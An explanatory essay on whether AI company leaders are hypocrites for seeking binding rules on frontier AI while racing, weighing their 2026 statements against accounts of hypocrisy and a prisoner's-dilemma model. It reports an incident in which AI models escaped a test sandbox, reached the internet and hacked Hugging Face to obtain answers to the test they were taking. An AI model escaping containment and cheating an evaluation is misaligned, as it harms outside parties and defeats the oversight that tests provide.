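# Are AI developers hypocrites for demanding binding rules while they race?

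## What AI developers have asked for, and the charge against them

Since 2023, the leaders of the few companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems have asked governments to regulate that work. The requests became frequent in 2026. On 30 November, the leaders of several rival companies made public appeals within hours of one another, while their companies kept building. Critics call this hypocrisy. The companies reply that no firm can usefully slow down alone, and that only a rule for all of them would work.

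### Frontier developers and the race

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The main ones in this dispute are OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman; Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI.

When people say these companies are racing, they partly mean that each tries to train a larger model than the last. In a training run, thousands of chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the numbers that make up a model until it performs well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points to more than a decade of evidence that capability rises with the computing power a developer uses, so the obvious way to get ahead is to use more. Developers also compete to release models sooner, because a better model takes customers from rivals.

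The newest part of the race is the use of AI to build the next AI. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI announced that it had built what it called an "automated research intern", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for the point at which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains the fear that each generation might build the next faster than people could build or check it.

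A binding rule is enforced by law, with penalties, and applies to every competitor, whereas a company can drop a voluntary pledge and its rivals need never make one. American policy has moved between the two. President Biden's executive order on AI placed requirements on developers. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, and on 2 June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts. His administration has also imposed restrictions without setting a general rule. That summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, Nolan reports.

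### From the Senate hearing to the July letter

Altman made the best-known early appeal in May 2023, before a US Senate committee. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety tests that models must pass before deployment, and audits by outside experts. A senator asked whether he would accept the six-month pause that an open letter had called for that spring, and he declined. In the transcript that AI Impacts (2023) collected, he answers that audits and standards matter, "not a calendar clock pause", though he expected that the company would one day find something it did not understand and would have to stop.

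OpenAI's written statements from that year went further. In February 2023 the company suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. In May it floated a collective cap on yearly growth in frontier capability, backed by an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI had therefore raised the idea of pacing, deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, three years before the companies adopted the word.

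Anthropic at first asked only for disclosure, which Amodei writes the company thought was the right demand until the risks became clearer. In 2025 and early 2026 it backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei's June 2026 paper went further and called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Axios reports that in the same month Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

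OpenAI published its own plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that June, writing that the choices at stake belong to democratic processes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's most important requirements: evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that allow comparison between companies, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", which ties the rules to government purchasing. It objects that these obligations depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. OpenAI also wanted an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

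By July the three best-known AI leaders had all put detailed proposals in writing, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared. All three wanted outside testing before release, limited to the small class of models powerful enough to do catastrophic harm. They disagreed about who should make the final decision. Only Amodei asked for compulsion by statute from the outset, with an agency that could block a model from the day it opened. Hassabis proposed a body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its reviews would start as voluntary and might later become a condition of entering the market. Altman proposed an American-led forum that would certify both countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

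Then, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed an accident in which its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

A week later, 1,134 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the count later reached 1,386. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that society may need "the option to buy time". They also write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

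They asked for the means to slow down later, with a third party able to verify that everyone was doing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan after talking to many of them. They named no limit and proposed no statute, and if Washington had granted the request in full, no developer would have had to change anything immediately.

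Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. But support was uneven. A rough count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. An employee's signature also doesn't establish the employer's position. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival laboratories for a discourse full of doom, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

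### September to December 2026

On 12 September Amodei went beyond asking for an option. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and said explicitly that this does not mean halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

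His plan had three steps, each of which would bind different parties. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and he called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that would need government help, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. The third was for the United States and other democracies to seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

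Altman answered within hours, agreeing about pacing and promising evaluators the same access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his post in full. Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development* (2026). On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements, and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

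On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, and keep those models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

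A signatory that does none of this faces no legal consequences. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, though the text leaves open that turning the measures into law may one day make sense. The accord sets no limit on capability or speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

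The appeals of 30 November were the most specific so far, at least from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government have power to block training as well as releases. All frontier developers would have to comply. He still rejects a general stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

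Altman and Brockman took a different line the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They present keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also propose requiring developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

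They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. They argue that rules must be shared so that cautious developers do not fall behind, and mention that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September set OpenAI back competitively. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026).

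Hassabis, also on 30 November, endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and that week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told an interviewer that there was no way forward without regulation. Two days later VandeHei and Allen wrote that, eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The state transparency laws predated the essay, and they mostly require developers to disclose information. Legislation had largely stalled in Washington, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought this could change once Democrats took over both houses of Congress in January.

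### Four charges

When the July letter came out, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied that the companies belong to the people asking for help, and that "they could just stop". The Next Web treated the remark as an accusation of bad faith, but Sinofsky was pointing out a mismatch between what these people ask for and what they do, and made no claim about their motives. These are different accusations and need separate evidence. Critics of the companies make at least four accusations, often together.

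**Inconsistency** is the charge that the companies do what their leaders say the law should forbid. The evidence is public and consists of the text of a demand and a record of what the same company did, so nobody's private beliefs matter. But the demand must be definite enough to breach, and the appeals of 2026 differ a good deal in how definite they are. The July signatories did not ask for anything to be forbidden, so no training run contradicts their letter. Altman and Brockman have not yet put a number on their limit. Amodei has put one on his waiting period, and anybody with access to Anthropic's records could compare it with the company's practice. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has so far given itself 14 days. The charge also depends heavily on whether the speaker claims that the conduct is wrong for anybody or only that everybody should give it up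 together.

The charge of **insincerity** is that people's statements don't match their beliefs. The usual version is that the leaders exaggerate the risk. The blogger Rod Trent, in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. Nate Soares of MIRI, an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, made the opposite charge. He complained that the July signatories wrote of "emerging risks" when many of them meant the end of humanity.

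The facts that would support either version are private, such as internal memos, messages between executives, or accounts from people who have left. Some evidence about staff is public. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a reckless race with OpenAI. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for solving alignment in superintelligent systems. These remarks are good evidence of what Coxon and Hubinger believe, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's chief executive.

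Critics also infer what developers believe from what they do. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. This inference depends on the unstated premise that someone who was truly that concerned would have delayed the sale.

The charge of **self-interest** is that the rules would help the companies proposing them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that firms shape for their own benefit. He argues that the plan imposes fixed costs, which a large laboratory can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Assessing this charge requires knowing what compliance costs, how that compares with revenue at firms of different sizes, and whether thresholds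 exempt the small ones. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a certification process would require. But a rule can enrich a company that proposed it sincerely, for other reasons. A critic who says that profit was the motive would need further evidence, for instance that the company favoured rules that hurt its rivals and resisted those that hurt only itself.

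One charge against AI companies is that they act in bad faith, asking for regulation in public and obstructing it in private. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote in September that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. According to Axios, OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

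The charge of hypocrisy has to be checked bill by bill, against lobbying disclosures, draft amendments, testimony and political donations. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have said they want national rules rather than a patchwork of state ones, so a company that fights a state audit bill may be acting on a preference it has stated openly. The charge is stronger if the company fought the state bill harder than it then pressed for a national version.

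## When a gap between words and conduct counts as hypocrisy

In everyday speech, a hypocrite is someone who does what he blames others for doing. Shea, in *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced*, calls this pattern the hypocritical conjunction and points out that it includes people who have done nothing vicious. An alcoholic father who scolds his children for heavy drinking is one example. So a mismatch between a developer's warnings and its training runs is a reason to ask whether the developer is hypocritical, but it doesn't settle the question. Philosophers disagree about what else hypocrisy requires.

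### Four accounts of hypocrisy

The word "hypocrisy" comes from the Greek *hupokrisis*, acting a part on stage, and on the simplest account a hypocrite is a pretender. The standard example is Molière's Tartuffe, who feigns piety to raise his social standing and seduce his benefactor's wife, and scolds others for their religious failings. Rossi (2018), in *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, calls such people clear-eyed hypocrites. An AI executive who warned of catastrophe to impress investors, while thinking the danger was imaginary, would be one.

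Many hypocrites are sincere. In the Bible, the prophet Nathan tells King David about a rich man who killed a poor man's only lamb. David is sincerely indignant, but Nathan replies that David is that man, because he has committed adultery with Bathsheba and caused her husband's death. It is also possible to pretend without being a hypocrite. Rossi imagines a customs official in Nazi Germany who professes loyalty to the regime while secretly granting visas to Jews, and few people would want to call him a hypocrite.

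Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, think that a hypocrite makes an unjustified exception of himself. In their example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the entrance test for American law schools, and Jeff reproaches Kate for it. If Jeff blamed himself as readily, it would be much harder to call him a hypocrite. They therefore define a hypocrite as someone who is blameworthy for violating a norm and is disposed to blame others for violating it but, without good reason, not himself. Hypocrisy is wrong because it is unfair, as moral norms apply to everybody equally.

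Rossi has two objections. The first is that the definition misses Tartuffe, the most famous hypocrite in literature. Blame involves actual resentment or indignation, and Tartuffe is only acting, so he doesn't really blame anyone. The second is that the definition misses some people who do blame themselves. Ted Haggard, an American evangelical preacher, publicly supported a ban on same-sex marriage while having sex with a male escort. Even if he reproached himself bitterly in private the whole time, most of us would still call him a hypocrite.

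On Rossi's own account, someone is a hypocrite about a norm, good or ideal if he is responsible for failing to respond to it appropriately, is disposed to communicate commitment to it, and is, without good reason, not disposed to accept blame from others for the failure. To "accept" blame here means to put up with it, which Haggard avoided by hiding what he did. The norm doesn't have to be moral. A man who professes vegetarianism for his health but secretly eats at a Brazilian steakhouse can be a hypocrite. The account also doesn't require any particular emotion, so it is the easiest one to apply to a company, which publishes commitments and answers its critics but doesn't feel resentment or guilt.

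Shea finds a gap in Rossi's definition. Her character Ann steals, resents other thieves, and always persuades herself that her circumstances make her stealing blameless. She doesn't hide it, and she tolerates other people's anger because she thinks they lack her moral insight. Ann doesn't count as a hypocrite under Rossi's definition because she puts up with blame, but she looks like an especially irritating one.

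Shea argues instead that hypocrites spare themselves the pain of blame they believe they deserve, while inflicting that pain on others. They can do so in their own minds, as Ann does, or by deceiving other people. Sally, another of Shea's characters, resents her ex-husband's infidelity. After remarrying, she begins an affair that she knows is just as wrong as his was, and keeps it secret. Shea writes that Ann should humble herself, whereas Sally should face the consequences of her affair.

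This account has problems. Shea considers a gay politician in a homophobic country who attacks an openly gay rival while privately seeing nothing wrong with homosexuality. He isn't avoiding blame he thinks he deserves, so she classes him as a dissembler who treats someone unjustly and regards his hypocrisy as incidental. Many people would call him a hypocrite first. Ann's case is also hard to explain, since she never believes that she deserves blame. Shea has to say that Ann believes stealing deserves blame and has evidence that she steals, though she doesn't examine it.

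### Weakness of will, changes of mind and admissions

In an example from Fritz and Miller, Nina believes that lying is wrong and feels awful every time she lies, but she keeps lying. They say she isn't a hypocrite when she blames other liars, because she holds herself to the same standard, even though she fails to meet it. Rossi would want to know whether she admits her failure. A chief executive who believed that his company ought to slow down alone, but gave in to his investors every quarter, would be in Nina's position. An executive who thinks that slowing down alone would be a mistake is not in that position, because he is acting on his own judgment, even if that judgment is wrong.

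People who change their minds also leave a gap between what they say now and what they did before. Fritz and Miller give the example of Laura, who was once rude to a colleague and thought nothing of it. She has since become considerate enough that she would blame herself if she remembered, so she is not a hypocrite now. Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, builds this into her definition by requiring that the speaker has shown a lack of commitment to the values in question and still lacks that commitment.

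In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In September its author, Amodei, called for slower progress himself, citing two developments from that summer. Someone who says what changed, and when, has explained his earlier conduct, and Anthropic's training runs in 2024 can't show that he betrayed a view he reached in 2026. The company's conduct since September is fair evidence of whether he has acted on that view.

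Some people openly admit that they fall short. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. In November he conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic had made many mistakes. These remarks count against the idea that he exempts his own company. The admission that Anthropic's lead speeds up the race gives critics something specific to hold against the company, but "many mistakes" is too vague to do so. An admission is also worth less if the speaker always goes on to justify the conduct.

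### Two norms that are easy to confuse

On every one of these accounts, we need to know which norm the speaker holds or professes before we can say whether he has broken it. Calls for slower AI development can express either of two norms:

- **Norm A:** each developer must slow down now, whatever others do.
- **Norm B:** the law should bind all developers, and each must comply once it does.

If a developer is training its next model as fast as it can in December 2026, when no American statute limits the pace, it is violating norm A by not slowing down. The norm already applies to the developer, and nothing its rivals do can excuse it.

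Norm B has two parts. The first requires legislators to pass a law, and a company doesn't violate that requirement by training a model. The second requires developers to obey the law once it takes effect. No such law exists yet, so racing violates norm A but not norm B. If Congress limited the pace of development and the company didn't slow down to comply, it would violate both.

A company could still fall short of norm B today by lobbying against the law it had asked for. Rossi's definition covers this, because an appropriate response to an ideal includes helping to bring it about. The lobbying would violate norm B largely regardless of how fast the company trained its models.

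A suspicious reader may think norm B is too convenient. Rossi discusses Jimmy, who condemns students for sucking up to professors but does it himself. When accused of hypocrisy, Jimmy says his norm forbids everyone except him from sucking up. Rossi concludes, a little reluctantly, that if Jimmy really holds this norm, he isn't a hypocrite, whatever his other faults. But he adds that Jimmy's original complaint implied a norm for everybody, and that his listeners could reasonably see the explanation as an evasion.

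Norm B is better than Jimmy's norm in that it makes no exception for the speaker. It would bind Anthropic and OpenAI on the same terms as Meta or xAI. A speaker can still use it to dodge criticism if he brings it up only after being accused of violating norm A, so it helps to check what he originally said.

### What the leaders asserted

Some of their statements plainly express norm B. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei, who wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a text about its push for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before Amodei's September essay. Altman and Brockman come close to rejecting norm A outright when they say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in the same post that asks for limits.

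Other statements sound much more like norm A. Amodei wrote in September that building AI "too fast is reckless". We don't normally excuse a reckless driver because other cars were speeding, so the natural reading is that building too fast is wrong for any company, whatever its rivals do. He went on to write, in bold type, that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. If "we" means each developer, the two statements together amount to norm A, and Anthropic would be reckless by its own chief executive's standard until it slowed down. If "we" means the industry as a whole, no single company can fulfil the duty, and the statement is much closer to norm B.

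The rest of the essay favours the collective reading. Amodei presented only one of his three steps, access for outside evaluators, as something Anthropic would do alone, and he left limits on speed to the industry as a whole. He also described Anthropic as having sought a middle way between not building AI and building it too fast, so he evidently didn't think the word "reckless" applied to his own company. Unlike Jimmy, he stated these conditions in the essay, before anyone could accuse him of breaking his word.

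Still, people repeat the sentences that leave out the conditions. A leader who knows that the public hears an unconditional norm, and who enjoys the credit for it while holding himself only to a conditional one, creates what Rossi calls a specious appearance of conformity. He can avoid this by always stating the condition in the same sentence as the warning.

Amodei did assert one norm that, like norm A, applies to each company whatever the others do. He called it "incumbent on every frontier AI company" to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. But this norm requires only general caution, so a company could satisfy it by tightening its security while training as fast as before.

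Some promises also depend on danger, regardless of what rivals do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather leave superintelligence unbuilt than give up human control to build it, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Amodei similarly said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. Racing doesn't break either promise until its condition is met, but after that it does, even if every competitor is racing too.

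However, the companies judge for themselves whether the condition is met. VandeHei and Allen recount an Axios report from November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. This makes the promises less hypothetical than they sound, but it doesn't show that the condition for either has been met, since the employees don't speak for the chief executives and a model that is unsafe to release today may be safe after more work.

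Critics often hold the companies to norm A without saying so. On the evening of Amodei's September essay, David Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without a law requiring it. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they had only been after regulatory capture or votes (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, so Sacks wasn't asking for the impossible. But continuing to build wouldn't prove bad faith, because a company that sincerely believed in norm B would do the same. Such a company could be badly mistaken about norm B without being hypocritical.

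Shea offers a better test. She describes Dave, who lies to his girlfriend Melinda but resents her for lying to him. He says the cases differ because he is coolheaded and she overreacts. Shea says that if this difference disappeared, Dave would find another. We can ask whether a developer would do the same with its reasons for not slowing down. Amodei says that the pace in democracies depends on coordination between companies and on America's lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than that lead. If American developers agreed on limits that fitted within the lead, and Anthropic then found a new obstacle, his position would start to look like Dave's. Those conditions haven't been met, so we don't yet know whether Anthropic would do this.

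### Subjunctive hypocrisy, and a test for companies

Philosophers call it subjunctive hypocrisy to blame someone for what you would have done in their place. In Isserow's example, Sam blames Sally for throwing a cigarette butt out of a car window. He has never littered, but he would have done the same in her situation. Many philosophers treat Sam like someone who litters and blames others for littering. Isserow disagrees, at least about whether Sam loses the right to blame. She thinks people can lose that right only if they have actually shown a lack of commitment, since most of us would do things we condemn under enough pressure.

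For Isserow, people can be hypocrites without doing the thing they condemn. For example, Molly and Naomi each decide to humiliate a certain boy if he invites them to the prom. He happens to ask Molly, who humiliates him, and Naomi then blames her for cruelty. Naomi hasn't humiliated anyone, but Isserow considers her an ordinary hypocrite because she had formed the intention to do so. Making plans to commit a wrong also counts, as does dismissing other people's efforts to prevent it.

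Subjunctive hypocrisy is useful here because no company has yet had the chance to break the law that norm B calls for. We can only ask whether a company would comply with the rule, and whether it would support the rule when a bill was close to passing.

Whether a company would comply with a law reveals less than whether it supports the law. With large enough penalties, nearly every company would comply, including those that had fought the law to the end, whereas support is voluntary. Support is most revealing when the bill is specific, has a real chance of passing, and would cost the company at least as much as its rivals. Isserow makes a similar point about people, that those who are truly committed to a value will accept losses and forgo gains for it. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race in September and boasting of a $30 trillion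 market. A speed limit could therefore cost Anthropic a great deal, but it could also cost the company little if it froze the competitors in their current order.

Amodei writes that outside evaluators have begun working with Anthropic and that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Berkowitz reports that Altman told *Fortune* in September that OpenAI wouldn't go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. These steps involve some sacrifice, so they are some evidence that the companies would accept a rule requiring about as much. But each company chose its own step and can reverse it. Anthropic also currently waits only 14 days before using a new model to build the next, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Someone who holds norm B can fall short of a future rule without hypocrisy, but Anthropic hasn't yet shown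 that it would accept the longer wait.

Evidence of hypocrisy would include a plan to move training abroad if the bill passed, or to split training runs to keep each under a legal threshold. A company with such a plan would be in Naomi's position even before the law existed. The record of what companies have done to actual bills is even better evidence, because no one has to guess.

### When a racing advocate of regulation is a hypocrite

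The conditions differ from one account to another:

- **Pretence:** the leader doesn't believe the warnings, or doesn't want the rule, and says otherwise to gain something by it. Racing is at most a clue to this.
- **Unjustified exception:** the leader blames rivals for racing, or would, but doesn't blame his own company for racing in the same circumstances.
- **Commitment:** the leader has professed norm A and his company races anyway, or has professed norm B and his company obstructs the law or breaks it, and in either case he deflects the blame without good reason.
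- **Avoiding deserved blame:** the leader believes that racing deserves blame, and either conceals how fast his company is going or keeps finding new reasons why its case is different.
- **Subjunctive hypocrisy:** the company would oppose or evade the rule if it were about to become law. On Isserow's stricter view, this counts against the leader only once it has shown itself, for instance in a plan.

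## The defence that only a rule for everyone can work

A developer that holds norm B can keep racing without breaking it, but still has to explain why it rejects norm A and doesn't slow down today if building AI too fast is dangerous. The companies answer with the level-playing-field defence, the argument that it is consistent for a company to demand a rule for everyone while declining to follow it alone.

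The strongest version of this defence starts from the fact that several companies can build frontier AI. If the most careful one stops, the others will build the next dangerous model almost as soon, and with fewer precautions. The careful company will also lose customers and researchers, and with them its influence over the others. Amodei puts a lot of weight on that influence. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that after a few such messages the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "race to the top". On this view, a worried developer should keep building and ask for a law, because stopping alone would badly hurt the company and protect almost nobody, while a law would slow every company without changing their relative positions.

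### A game with two companies

Axios calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In a version with two AI companies, each chooses to restrain itself or to race. Each number measures how good a result is for the first company, and the second company faces the same numbers with the roles swapped.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
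|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the company gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better by 1 in either case, so both companies race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Neither has miscalculated, and replacing their chief executives with more thoughtful ones wouldn't help unless the new ones valued the results differently.

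Suppose a law imposes a penalty, *p*, on any company that races. Racing then yields 4 − *p* against a restrained rival and 1 − *p* against a racing one, while restraint still yields 3 and 0. So restraint is better in both cases whenever *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, racing yields 2.5 or −0.5. Both companies therefore restrain themselves whatever they expect of each other, so both get 3 and neither incurs the penalty.

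Each company gains 2 from this law. It can therefore prefer mutual restraint, race as long as there is no rule, and sincerely ask the government to punish it for racing. Amodei asked for something like this in June, when he called for enforcement "with teeth". If regulators detect only half of all violations, the penalty must be more than 2 to have the same effect, which is one reason to want outside evaluators inside the companies.

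But the company would do better still under a law that restrained only its rival, because it would then get 4. We can therefore learn little about a company's sincerity from its request for a rule until we know whether the rule would bind it as tightly as everyone else.

### Changing the numbers

Suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the lone racer would take all the blame for an accident. Each company now does better to hold back if the other does, since 3 is more than 2, and should race only if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company will hold back without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that the other will too. If the probability that the other holds back is *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is more than one half. An inspector whom both companies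 trusted could be enough to give them that confidence.

A leader who says "we would slow down if the others did" claims to be a conditional cooperator, someone who will do their part if enough others do theirs. That claim is plausible in the assurance game but not in the original game, where a company that knew its rival would hold back would still gain by racing. The July letter, which asked for a way to verify that everyone was slowing down, fits the assurance game better. Amodei's insistence on a legal mandate suggests he thinks the companies, or at least some of them, are in the original game.

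Companies can also choose more than once. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a pause that one company starts alone and ends if nobody follows. He adds that the company could define the pause to suit its own teams, and could move staff to alignment and product work without dismissing them. In the original game, pausing alone for one round gives the company 0 instead of 1. If the rival then joins, both get 3 instead of 1 in every later round. Over ten later rounds the company gains 20, so the pause is worth trying if the rival has more than a one-in-twenty chance of joining.

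This calculation makes a pause look better than it is, because it assumes that the company can regain its old position afterwards. If AI is speeding up AI research, a company that falls a little behind may fall further behind every month. Still, calling the race a prisoner's dilemma isn't enough to show that restraint without a law is pointless. A developer also has to show that its rivals probably wouldn't follow, or that it couldn't recover if they didn't.

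The two-by-two table also offers only two choices, whereas a real company can decide how much to slow down. A developer with a three-month lead can wait six weeks and still be ahead. Waiting might reduce its payoff against a racing rival from 1 to 0.9, say. A company that would lose too much by stopping may therefore still have room for a good deal of caution.

Finally, the game explains why companies race but doesn't justify it, because the payoffs cover only the two companies. Suppose that each company that races also exposes the public to an expected harm of 5. If its rival is racing, a company still gains 1 by joining in, so it races, because the harm to the public doesn't count in its own payoff. Two factories that dump waste in a river because cleaning it would raise their prices could have the same payoff table, and most of us would blame them for the pollution even while we campaigned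 for a law against it.

To justify it, a developer has to show that four things are true:

- Stopping alone would barely lower the risk.
- Stopping alone would cost the company a great deal.
- The company would comply with the rule it asks for.
- The company already takes the steps it can afford to take alone.

### "They could just stop"

Sinofsky's reply to the July letter, "they could just stop", is literally true. Nobody forces Anthropic or OpenAI to begin a training run. According to Axios, Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training its models, which shows that a company can stop for a while. So when leaders say that no company can slow down alone, they can only mean that the company would lose too much for what slowing down would achieve.

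When Sacks dared the companies in September to slow down without a law, he was only testing whether their leaders meant what they said. He was not asking because he thought AI was too dangerous. In an interview that month for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fears were "becoming a panic".

The people who really want the companies to stop make a better argument. This autumn they had a long dispute over a position nicknamed SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which the blogger Scott Alexander had attacked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that you need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right to most people when someone imposes a serious risk on others without their consent. The developer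 then has to show that stopping alone would achieve little, not just that it might.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, gives the standard reason for thinking so. Precautions cost money and time, so only a company with a lead can afford many of them. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

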